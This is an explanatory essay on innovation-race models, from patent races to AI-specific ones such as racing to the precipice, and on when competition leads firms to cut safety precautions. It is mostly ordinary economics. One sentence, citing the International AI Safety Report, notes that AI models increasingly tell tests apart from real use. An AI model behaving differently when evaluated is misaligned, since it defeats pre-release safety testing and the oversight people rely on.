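# Races for one prize and races for temporary profits: what innovation models predict about safety

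## Two kinds of innovation race and the safety failures each predicts

In an innovation race, firms spend money on research to develop something new before their rivals do. Economists have built mathematical models of such races for about half a century, mostly to work out how much firms spend and which firm ends up ahead. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have since used these models to ask whether, and when, racing makes firms less careful about the safety of their products.

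How a race affects safety may depend on what the firms are racing for. In a single-prize race, one competitor wins a reward large enough to end the competition. In a continuing race, firms innovate repeatedly and the lead can change, so there is no final winner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, noted that much of the discussion of AI races assumed a definite endpoint, and that AI companies might instead be in a "perpetual R&D race" to stay ahead of one another. A natural guess is that a single prize tempts firms to be briefly reckless near the finish, while a continuing race reduces safety a little with every product generation, but whether this holds depends on some distinctions that are easy to blur.

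### A telephone and a spreadsheet

On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a telephone. Alexander Graham Bell's, a patent application, came first, and Elisha Gray's arrived only hours later (Hounshell 1980, *Two Paths to the Telephone*). Bell got the patent on 7 March, after a dispute that still bothers some historians. *Bell's Heart On The Line*, by Connelly, mentions the suggestion that Bell had worked some of Gray's ideas into his papers. Today, when two people invent the same thing independently, the right to a European patent belongs to whoever filed first (European Patent Office, *Persons entitled to apply for and obtain European patents*).

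Treating a patent as a single prize is a simplification. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that patents don't generally stop imitation, and the loser may still earn something. The contest is still a race because the reward jumps when a firm files before its rival. Filing a day before the rival is worth far more than filing a day after, but filing forty-one days ahead is worth hardly more than filing forty.

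The spreadsheet market worked differently. VisiCalc, the first program of its kind, had the early lead. Lotus 1-2-3 came out in January 1983 at $495, nearly twice VisiCalc's list price, and by October a trade magazine reported that it was outselling VisiCalc. Lotus then dominated for almost a decade. Microsoft brought Excel to the PC in late 1987, reviewers preferred it, and by 1992 it had passed 1-2-3 in the reader rankings of *PC World*. This history comes from *Major Markets*, a chapter by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, who suggest that Lotus took so long to fall because users knew software products often leapfrog each other. A customer who expects the next upgrade to catch up has no reason to switch today, and customers gave up on 1-2-3 only after two disappointing generations.

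The reward for leading the spreadsheet market lasted only while no rival had a clearly better product, and it shrank over a period of years. The short tenure of leading AI models looks more like this than like Bell's patent. But Excel took first place in spreadsheets and kept it, so a race can seem to be continuing for a decade and then mostly stop.

### The vocabulary of the models

In this literature, a "rent" is the extra profit a firm earns from having a better product than its rivals, and a decaying rent is one that shrinks as those rivals catch up or overtake the firm. The idea is central to theories of "creative destruction", in which future research threatens to destroy the rents that current research creates (Howitt and Aghion, 1992, *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*).

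A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The event may be a discovery, the loss of a lead or an accident. Hazard rates can be added up over time, but the total is higher than the probability that the event has happened. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the conversion for a hazard of 1 percent a month. After a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.12, while the probability that the event has happened is about 11 percent. The probability is lower because December's hazard applies only if the event did not happen from January to November.

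Flow profit is what a firm earns per unit of time while it holds a given position, such as market leader. Continuation value is today's value of all the profit it expects if it stays in business. Suppose a leader earns $12 million a year, loses the lead at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and earns nothing afterwards. At an interest rate of 5 percent, its continuation value is 12 divided by (0.05 + 0.5), or about $22 million, which is less than two years' profit. If it faced no threat of displacement, its continuation value would be 12 divided by 0.05, or $240 million.

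The same accounting applies before anyone has won. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), the value of being in the race depends on three things: the firm's gain from winning, weighted by its own hazard rate of discovery; its loss if the rival wins, weighted by the rival's hazard rate; and the running cost of research.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per firm, such that no firm could do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. It need not be good for anyone. Fudenberg and colleagues also rule out empty threats by requiring every decision to be worth taking at the moment the firm takes it. Without this requirement, a latecomer could bind itself to keep researching no matter what, which might scare off a rival with a head start. A Markov perfect equilibrium also requires strategies to depend only on the current state of the race (who is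 ahead, and by how much), not on how the firms got there.

### Effort, gambles and precaution

People who say that competition makes firms "take risks" may mean any of several things. A firm may put more effort into research, through more staff, more money or longer hours. It may make a variance choice, which is a choice between a predictable project and a gamble with a similar average result. For example, one design will be ready in twelve months, while another is equally likely to take six months or eighteen. Or the firm may cut precaution, which is the time, money or computing power it spends on making a product safer but slower to develop.

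A firm can expand its research or take technical risks without cutting safety tests. It can double its research staff and test as thoroughly as before, or bet everything on an untried design and still spend a year checking the result. The most important difference between taking technical risks and cutting safety tests is who gets hurt. The firm and its investors lose if an untried design fails, but skipping safety tests may also harm people who use the product or are near it. Some decisions involve both kinds of risk. Shipping an untested product gambles with the firm's own reputation and with other people's safety, which makes evidence about such decisions harder to interpret.

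Most patent-race models contain only research effort. Doraszelski's firms choose how fast to acquire knowledge, and in the first example that Fudenberg and colleagues work through, firms choose only whether to stay in the race or drop out. Neither model includes accidents, so predicting safety from them requires an extra premise, usually that speed and safety draw on the same limited resources. The predictions are only as good as that premise. It is at least plausible for AI because, as Gan observes, capability research, safety research and customer services all run on the same chips. But a firm that can raise more money can buy more of everything, and then a burst of research effort implies nothing about testing.

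Research on contests and tournaments also studies variance choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), by Domingos and Han, credits behavioural studies in that field with establishing important links between competition and risk-taking, but adds that they rarely examine repeated technological races in which a risky action both speeds up progress and builds up private risk. A finding about private risk concerns a competitor's willingness to endanger itself, and its willingness to endanger others could be larger or smaller.

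Models written specifically for AI tend to include precaution, but many of them don't represent time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes the 2016 racing-to-the-precipice model as a static race, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes some more recent work as static games in which firms make once-and-for-all decisions. A static model can show how much a race reduces safety, but not whether the loss comes early or late, which is what both predictions are about.

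### The harm a firm doesn't pay for

A firm can take too little precaution even without a rival. One reason is that some harms are externalities, meaning they fall on people outside the transaction and the firm that caused them doesn't pay for them. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A brake failure would endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the customers in the car. Lawsuits and regulation make the manufacturer pay for some of this harm, but a company can't pay more than everything it owns. Askell and colleagues note that a firm may therefore give too little weight to the worst cases.

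Suppose one more month of testing lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by two percentage points. The month is worth $2 million to society. If the firm would pay only a quarter of the damage, the month is worth $0.5 million to the firm. This gap exists even if the firm has no rivals.

If the month of testing costs $1 million in wages and delayed sales, the firm skips it, though society would want it done. The externality alone causes this failure, even without a competitor. If the month costs $0.4 million, a firm with no rival does the testing. With a rival, a month's delay also brings an expected loss of $0.3 million in business, which raises the cost to $0.7 million, so the firm skips the testing.

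Only the second case is corner-cutting in the sense used here: taking less precaution than the firm would take if it had no rival. A firm with very low standards isn't cutting corners in this sense if its standards would be just as low without a rival. Slack testing at a company in a race is therefore not, by itself, evidence that racing lowered its standards.

Gan similarly distinguishes the contest for the prize from what the paper calls the hazard externality, which arises because each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. This externality is narrower than the usual one because it counts only the damage a catastrophe does to other labs' stakes, not losses to everyone else. It would therefore disappear if there were only one lab, even though a catastrophe would still harm the public.

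Rivalry doesn't have to lead firms to cut corners on safety. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made these companies bear more of the cost of failure, which limits how far any of them can lower their safety standards.

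### The two predictions as tests

The last sprint is a sharp fall in precaution, or a sharp rise in risk-taking, as the end of a race nears. In a single-prize race, the prediction is that weekly testing would stay fairly level and then drop just before the finish. Level testing up to the end would be evidence against this, and so would an equally steep drop in a project with no competitor, since people rush before all sorts of deadlines.

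The test also only works if competitors can tell when the finish is near. Some patent-race models assume a constant hazard rate of discovery, so the expected remaining wait is the same on the hundredth day as on the first, and competitors have no reason to sprint towards the end. The prediction applies to races with visible stages or a measure of progress that everyone can watch.

Chronic corner-cutting is a shortfall in precaution that recurs with every product generation, with no final peak. It can be measured as the gap between the care a firm takes over each release and the care it would take without rivals. This gap is predicted to be similar in size at every release. The prediction fails if the gap closes after a generation or two, or if nearly all of the shortfall occurs in one release.

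The two patterns are easiest to confuse if chronic corner-cutting includes a small rush before every launch. Someone who watched a single launch would see testing collapse in the final weeks and might reasonably report a last sprint, so telling the patterns apart requires observing several generations. The link to rewards also needs checking. If precaution collapses once and for all in a race where the lead keeps changing hands, or erodes steadily in a race for one prize, then the pattern exists but the proposed explanation for it is wrong.

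The no-rival benchmark is the hardest quantity to observe, because nobody can run the same company twice, once with competitors and once without. Experimenters can set up both conditions in a laboratory, but studies of real firms need substitutes, such as the same firm in a period when its lead was safe.

### Why the timing matters

A safety agency with few inspectors has to decide when to use them. If firms neglect safety only near the end of a race, the agency should inspect shortly before the race ends, though it is hard to know when that will be. If firms neglect safety throughout, the agency should inspect every release, because it will miss repeated shortfalls if it holds its inspectors back for a decisive moment.

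The choice of policy instrument also depends on timing. Lawsuits and lost customers punish a firm after the harm, so they work best when the firm expects to keep selling products. A continuing race leaves time for these penalties between product generations. Askell and colleagues argue that if AI progress came in a sudden leap, liability and market forces might do little, and measures that apply beforehand, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, might do more. Their argument rests partly on the size of the harm, however, since a large enough catastrophe would make lawsuits impossible even in a continuing race.

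The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI regulators. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. That weakens any plan that relies on a single final check before release.

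Neglect and the harm it causes can also happen at different times. Gan's scenario follows AI labs through an 18-month period of accelerating progress at full speed, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If danger did build up that way, a constant shortfall in precaution would still do most of its damage at the end. The benefits of safety research also come late. With Gan's numbers, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A lab that did too little of this research in its first months might not see an accident until its last months, and an investigator who assumed that the neglect happened around the same time as the accident would wrongly blame a final sprint.

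## Theory of patent races for one prize

In the earliest game-theory models of patent races, the first firm to make an invention takes the whole reward, and each firm's effort stays constant from the start of the race until the discovery (Loury, *Market Structure and Innovation*, 1979; Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980; Lee and Wilde, 1980). Firms increase their effort during the race only in models where the race has a closing date, or where progress is visible and the rivals stay close together.

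### Races without memory

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth V. A firm that works harder has a higher hazard rate of discovery, so we measure its effort by that rate, x. Its rival's effort is y, and the interest rate is r. Effort costs c(x), which rises more and more steeply as x grows.

Loury, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz, assumed that a firm pays for its research once, at the start, as it would if the main expense were building a laboratory. Its expected payoff is then

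xV / (r + x + y) − c(x)

The fraction works like the continuation value of a market leader who may lose the lead. The firm wins at rate x, so xV is its expected winnings per unit of time. These winnings stop when either firm makes the discovery, which happens at rate x + y, and interest reduces the value of whatever comes late. Lee and Wilde assumed instead that the firm pays as it goes, as it would if the main expense were researchers' wages. The cost then moves inside the fraction:

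(xV − c(x)) / (r + x + y)

Whether firms fund research with a one-off payment or as a running cost matters for some questions. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, shows that an extra competitor makes each firm try less hard when the cost is a one-off payment and harder when it is a running cost, though he warns that the two aren't really the same quantity.

Effort is constant over time in both versions because firms choose it once and for all. Vickers shows that it stays constant in the pay-as-you-go version even when firms can change it whenever they like. The chance of a discovery today depends only on today's effort. If nobody has made the discovery by June, the race from then on is the same as the one that began in January, with the same prize and the same odds, so the best level of effort is the same too. Past research that didn't produce the invention gives a firm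 no advantage, so neither firm can be ahead. Vickers concludes that these are not, properly speaking, models of races.

A single prize is therefore not enough to produce a final sprint. If rivalry reduced safety testing in such a race, it would do so by the same amount every day until someone won, which is closer to the steady neglect people expect from a continuing race.

A final date changes this, even if progress still doesn't accumulate. Reinganum (1981, 1982) let firms vary their effort over time and found that it rose. Vickers gives two reasons. Reinganum's firms discount their costs but not the prize, so the prize keeps growing relative to the cost of pursuing it, and nobody can win after the final date. When he corrects the discounting and keeps the final date, effort still rises. With two firms, no interest and a cost of x²/2 for effort x, his equations give each firm an effort near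 two thirds of V when the date is far off and V when it arrives. Effort rises because a firm's gain from success is the prize minus what it could expect from continuing without success, and that expectation falls to zero by the final date. Most of the rise comes late. When the time left equals the average wait for a discovery in the steady race, effort is only about 0.79V, with more than 60 percent of the increase still to come.

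### When a small lead ends the race

Most research accumulates, and competitors usually have some idea of who is ahead. In the simplest models, these two conditions end the competition almost immediately.

In the first example in Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, which is just the time it has spent on research, so no firm can gain experience faster than another. The prize is large enough to support one firm's research to the end but too small to support two. If one firm starts earlier, the other drops out at once, however small the head start, even though discovery is random and the late starter could have made it first.

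The argument works backwards. Research loses money at first, because an inexperienced firm rarely discovers anything, but it becomes worthwhile later. If both firms kept going, the early starter would be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against an active rival. From then on it would never leave, so the late starter would have to. The late starter can work this out on the first day, so it spends nothing on research. Fudenberg and colleagues call this "ε-preemption", where ε stands for an arbitrarily small amount.

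To stay in the race, a follower needs some prospect of becoming the favourite, not just some chance of winning. Fudenberg and colleagues create such a prospect by splitting the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. A follower with less experience may happen to make the preliminary invention first and so overtake the leader in one step, perhaps by enough that the former leader quits. The follower may also set itself a time limit, because once the leader has built up enough experience, it would carry on even after losing the first stage, and leapfrogging it would be worth much less.

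A follower can also stay in the race because firms learn of each other's moves with a delay. In another example, firms advance one or two steps per period, going fast costs more than twice as much as going slowly, and each firm sees its rival's moves only after the period ends. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then goes slowly. When the gap is one step, both firms randomize. Suppose the prize is worth 20, a slow period costs 1 and a fast one costs 3, and the leader needs one more step while the follower needs two. If the leader were certain to go slowly, the follower would spend 3 to force a tie and get an even chance of the prize. If the leader were certain to go fast, the follower would quit, but then the leader would do better by going slowly. In equilibrium, the leader goes fast 70 percent of the time and the follower quits 80 percent of the time.

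With these numbers, firms that are exactly level research at full speed when they are within six steps of the finish. Further out they randomise, because racing at full speed over that distance would cost each firm more than half the prize. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a race that starts from a tie as a burst of research followed eventually by a monopoly. The burst comes while the firms are level, which may be well before the finish, and the shorter the delay in information, the smaller the lead needed to end it.

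*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players who take turns to advance, with no luck involved. The outcome depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it has to go. A player further from the finish can still be effectively ahead, and deter the other, if it values the prize enough. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and when rivalry does change its behaviour, it does so only in the first stage. Vickers adds that as the gaps between turns become very short, the set of starting positions from which rivalry matters shrinks to almost nothing, given some plausible conditions on how effort turns into progress.

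### A two-stage race in numbers

These results assume that a follower can foresee that it will lose. When luck affects every stage, followers have a reason to continue. Harris and Vickers analysed such contests in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. Vickers had already solved a small version by hand, which is simple enough to illustrate with dollar amounts.

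Two firms compete for a patent worth $100 million. Each must complete two stages of research, and each can see the other's progress. The interest rate is zero. To complete stages at a hazard rate of x per year, a firm must spend 50x² million dollars a year. Averaging one stage every two years therefore costs $12.5 million a year, and averaging one every year costs $50 million a year.

The solution starts with the case where both firms have one stage left. Let W be each firm's expected profit from this position, in millions of dollars. A firm that succeeds gains 100 − W, so it should raise its effort, x, until the marginal cost of effort equals that gain, which gives 100x = 100 − W. Each firm wins half the time, and the race lasts 1/(2x) years on average, so W is 50 minus the expected research cost of 25x. Solving the two equations gives an effort of two thirds and a W of about $33.3 million.

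Suppose one firm is a stage ahead. If the follower completes its next stage, it only ties the race, a position worth $33.3 million, while the leader wins the patent by completing its own next stage. Solving for both firms at once gives a value of $62.2 million for the leader's position and $8.3 million for the follower's. The same method, applied to these values, gives the value of each firm's position at the start of the race.

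| Position | Effort (stages per year) | Research spending per year | Loss from pausing research for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, two stages left (each firm) | 0.359 | $6.4 million | $0.54 million |
| One stage ahead | 0.378 | $7.1 million | $0.60 million |
| One stage behind | 0.250 | $3.1 million | $0.26 million |
| Level, one stage left (each firm) | 0.667 | $22.2 million | $1.85 million |

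If the follower catches up here, both firms sprint, spending more than three times what they spent at the start. The former leader's position has lost nearly half its value, so winning would now improve it by $66.7 million instead of $37.8 million.

But the sprint usually doesn't happen, because a firm that is one stage ahead has a 60 percent chance of finishing before its rival draws level. In those races, the two firms' combined spending falls from $12.9 million a year to $10.3 million before the finish. The other 40 percent end in a sprint. Vickers also solved a three-stage version, in which a leader's effort can depend more on how close its rival is than on how close the finish is. A leader with two stages to go and a rival just behind works nearly twice as hard as a leader with one stage to go and a rival two stages back.

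The last column of the table adds safety to the model by assuming that research stops during a safety test. It shows what a month of testing costs a firm in lost prospects, minus the research money saved. Because the interest rate is zero, a firm without a rival would lose nothing by waiting, so the whole cost comes from rivalry. Suppose a one-month test is worth $1 million to the firm because it prevents accidents the firm would have to pay for. The firm runs the test unless the rivals are level in the final stage, where the delay costs $1.85 million. If the firm could test and do research at the same time without slowing either, the delay cost would disappear and the firm would have no reason to skip the test.

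The pattern of effort doesn't depend on Vickers's particular cost formula. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) allow for interest, overheads and a wide range of cost functions in a two-stage race. They prove that the leader outspends the follower, that both speed up if the follower catches up, and that competition is most intense when both are in the final stage. They couldn't prove what happens when a firm first takes the lead, since it has less to fear from its rival but is also nearer the prize. In most of their simulations the leader speeds up and the follower slows down, though in some the leader eases off. Real people may not behave this way. *Racing with uncertainty*, a later laboratory experiment with the same main title as the 1987 paper, gave the theory only limited support.

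### Why the firm behind gambles

In the models so far, a firm chooses how hard to work or whether to continue, but it can't choose between a predictable method and a gamble. In the earlier example, a firm chooses between a design that will be ready in twelve months and one that is equally likely to take six or eighteen. Both take twelve months on average. If the firm's rival will finish in ten months, the predictable design will lose, while the gamble has a one-half chance of winning. If the rival will finish in fourteen months, the predictable design will win, and gambling reduces the firm's chance of winning to one half. When only the first to finish wins the prize, losing by a year is no worse than losing by a day, so a firm that expects to lose has little to fear from a gamble that goes badly.

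The gamble can improve the chance of winning even when it takes longer on average. A design equally likely to take nine months or twenty-five averages five months more than the predictable one, but it still beats the ten-month rival half the time.

Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, analyzes this in a contest that unfolds over time. (A Hail Mary is a long, desperate throw in American football.) Two competitors pay a running cost to stay in. At each moment, each picks a safe method, which makes steady progress, or a risky one, which makes random progress. The leader wins the whole prize at a constant hazard rate, and in the basic version the follower can't win without first taking the lead.

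The follower always chooses the risky method, however slow it is on average, until it falls so far behind that it quits. It stays in the race longer when the prize is bigger relative to the running cost. When the risky method is no faster on average, the follower stays in only because it can gamble. As the randomness shrinks to zero, the follower quits as soon as it falls behind at all, as in the first example from Fudenberg and colleagues.

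The leader's choice depends on how much faster the risky method is, on average, than the safe one. If it is no faster, the leader uses the safe method. If it is much faster, both competitors use the risky one. If it is somewhat faster, the leader uses the safe method while the gap is small but switches to the risky one when the follower is close to giving up, because a lucky result would make the follower quit.

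Liu's contest ends at a random time that competitors can't predict. The follower's gambling depends on how far behind it is, whatever the date, and if the lead changes hands, the new follower becomes the one that gambles. Gambling would be concentrated near the end only if competitors knew when the end was.

According to *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, a contestant in a contest with a fixed number of rounds should make its results as variable as possible when its position is weak, including when it has done badly in earlier rounds, and as predictable as possible when its position is strong. A contestant in a middling position sometimes does best with a level of variability in between.

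The number of rounds left affects how weak a position is. Suppose that in normal play each round moves the gap between two contestants by one point, in either direction with equal chance. A contestant two points behind with sixteen rounds to go has about a 23 percent chance of finishing ahead and a 17 percent chance of a tie. With one round to go, it can't win or tie through normal play. A desperate move that wins the contest one time in five is therefore a bad idea with sixteen rounds left but the only sensible choice with one.

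So a known finish can increase gambling late in the race, but mainly by the firm that is behind, while the leader becomes more careful. In a sprint in effort, both firms speed up, and they do so when they are level. To tell the two patterns apart in a real race, an observer would want to know which firm took the risk and how far behind it was.

### When to expect a sprint, and when competition dies out

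In these models, both rivals sharply increase their effort near the end only if they know the end is near, either because progress accumulates towards a visible finish or because the race has a closing date. If firms can't tell how much work remains, and past work doesn't help predict when success will come, the race is memoryless and firms face the same situation every day. If the race ends at a set amount of progress rather than on a date, the rivals must also be close to each other as they near the finish.

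Even when these conditions hold, some of the acceleration may not come from rivalry. Grossman and Shapiro show that a firm working alone on a multi-stage project also increases its effort as it advances, provided the interest rate is positive, because the reward is getting nearer.

Competition can also fade as the end approaches. Vickers shows this with a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead of its rival. Both firms try hard when they are level. When one is two stages ahead, its effort is half what it was when they were level, and its rival's is an eighth. Effort falls near the finish because a firm can approach it only by widening its lead.

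Overheads can have the same effect on an ordinary race. If keeping a laboratory open adds $5 million a year to each firm's costs in the two-stage race for $100 million, a firm that falls behind leaves immediately. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a follower quits when drawing level would be worth less than the lowest average cost of completing a stage. Here drawing level would be worth about $28.7 million, and the lowest average cost is $31.6 million. The first stage therefore decides who gets the patent, and each firm spends about $18.5 million a year on it, including overheads. The winner of that stage completes the second alone, spending $10 million a year. The prize and the research are the same as before, but rivalry now puts pressure on safety testing only in the first stage.

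## Theory of AI races for one decisive prize

Unlike most patent-race models, the single-prize models written for AI assume from the start that a competitor that takes more care moves more slowly.

### The racing-to-the-precipice model

The best-known of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

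A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival and measures how much more it values winning than the rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

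Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so how much a team can gain by skimping depends on μ, the upper limit of capability. If μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution will seldom overtake another. If μ is 0.2, a team's choice of safety level affects its ranking far more than its capability does.

In this model, a team with no rival would choose complete safety, since its score matters only relative to another team's. All the risk therefore comes from teams cutting corners to beat rivals. Teams ignore harm to bystanders and take care only because a disaster would wipe out their own payoff.

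### Why the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity

Armstrong and colleagues consider three cases that differ in what the teams know about capabilities. The public-information case, in which every team knows every other team's capability, gives the simplest formula.

Suppose the most capable team leads the second by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. To win, the second team must make up the difference by being less safe, so it needs a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to it, because that is the probability that its own AI will work. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team values that outcome at 1 − e. Overtaking pays only if

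s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake. It has no reason to stop below that level, since it would win either way and would only be endangering itself. Safety can't exceed 1, so a leader whose lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity is completely safe.

For example, let the leader's capability be 1.5, the second team's 1.2, and enmity 0.6. The lead is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. At that level, winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the second team, so it gains nothing by cutting its own safety to win. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 it would get by losing. If the leader chose 0.4, winning would be worth only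 0.1 to the second team and losing 0.16, so the leader would be taking an unnecessary risk.

The second team's choice of safety level keeps the leader from being safer. In equilibrium, the second team sets its safety at 0.2, which gives both teams a score of 1.0, and the leader wins the tie. If the leader raised its safety slightly, it would lose to a team whose AI had an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

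With a lead of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the leader would be completely safe. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.3.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

If teams know only their own capabilities, the more capable ones take more care. With n teams, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

If teams don't even know their own capabilities, they all choose the same level of safety. A small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also raises the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because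 developers knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which routes were likely to lead to it.

The table applies their formulas to races in which capabilities range from 0 to 2, and shows the average probability of disaster.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
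| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. When information is public, extra teams add danger because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average lead with n teams is μ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it.

Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. If capabilities range up to 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

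The race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the model's parameters. If capabilities range only up to 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 56 percent chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and a 42 percent chance when each knows both. Teams that know each other's capabilities feel less pressure to cut safety when the gap between them is wide, but they cut it drastically when the gap is narrow.

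Teams can also make the prize less decisive by pledging to donate part of their profits if they win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that such a pledge affects safety in the same way as a fall in enmity. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, suppose each team pledges half the prize to causes that all the teams value as highly as their own profits. Effective enmity halves to 0.3, and the leader becomes completely safe. If the teams instead regard the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls only to 0.375, and the leader's safety rises to 0.8.

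### Why the model doesn't predict a last sprint

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, and then one of them wins. The model predicts low safety when the top teams are close, but it doesn't predict when the shortfall occurs. A winner with a safety level of 0.5 may have skimped evenly for years, or it may have tested properly until the final month and then stopped, and the risk is the same in both cases. The model is therefore not evidence for or against a last sprint. In multi-stage patent races, by contrast, firms that draw level near the finish change their behaviour during the race.

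Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could model how teams arrive at their choices. In their conclusion, they suggest that a race that takes some time might produce a "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others until nobody gains by going further. If that happened during a real race, safety would decline and then level off, perhaps long before the race ended. They describe the ratchet in words but don't derive it.

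Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, do draw a conclusion about timing. They generalize the 2013 model to races in which luck also matters. Two states compete for a powerful military technology, and the one with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. How much more likely depends on a number called the decisiveness of the race. At a decisiveness of 6, for example, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 about 95 percent. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the lead divided by enmity, as before.

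More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that know only their own capabilities (private information) and for states that know no one's capabilities, including their own. When all states' capabilities are known to everyone (public information), they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely indecisive one. They also find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, which means above a decisiveness of 6 in the case they plot.

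From this they infer that states will put safety first in the early stages of development, when progress is very uncertain, and cut corners later. Their example is the atomic bomb. Physicists in several countries published important results on nuclear fission while nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, with estimates ranging from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States tested one in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere.

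The inference is plausible, but it isn't a result of the model, which compares separate races with different levels of decisiveness. Applying the model to the stages of a single race requires assuming that decisiveness rises as the work advances and that states treat each stage as a new race, without planning ahead. The history is also hard to interpret. The war would have encouraged both secrecy and haste whatever the physicists knew about uranium. Teller's colleagues did investigate the danger he feared and found it improbable, and Germany, the rival that had prompted the project, had surrendered by the time of the test.

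Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, instead study when a state deploys a technology before learning how to make it safe. If two rival states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close rival is more dangerous than a distant one, at least while hostility is moderate.

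### Racing for a prize with a negative expected value

The 2013 model gives a disaster a payoff of 0, the lowest possible, so a winning team's expected payoff is never worse than a disaster. The model has no option of leaving the technology unbuilt. If that option is added, firms might compete to build something they would all prefer nobody built.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does.

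The model also has a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda explain, in a piece published by their public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), that doom would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win while others are racing.

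For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, every firm loses 200 if doom occurs, and the probability of doom is 40 percent. The expected payoff from building AGI first is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A firm with no rivals would do better not to build AGI and get 0. But if another firm is going to build it anyway, staying out has an expected payoff of −80, because the firm faces the same risk of doom with no chance of the prize. It therefore prefers to build AGI itself.

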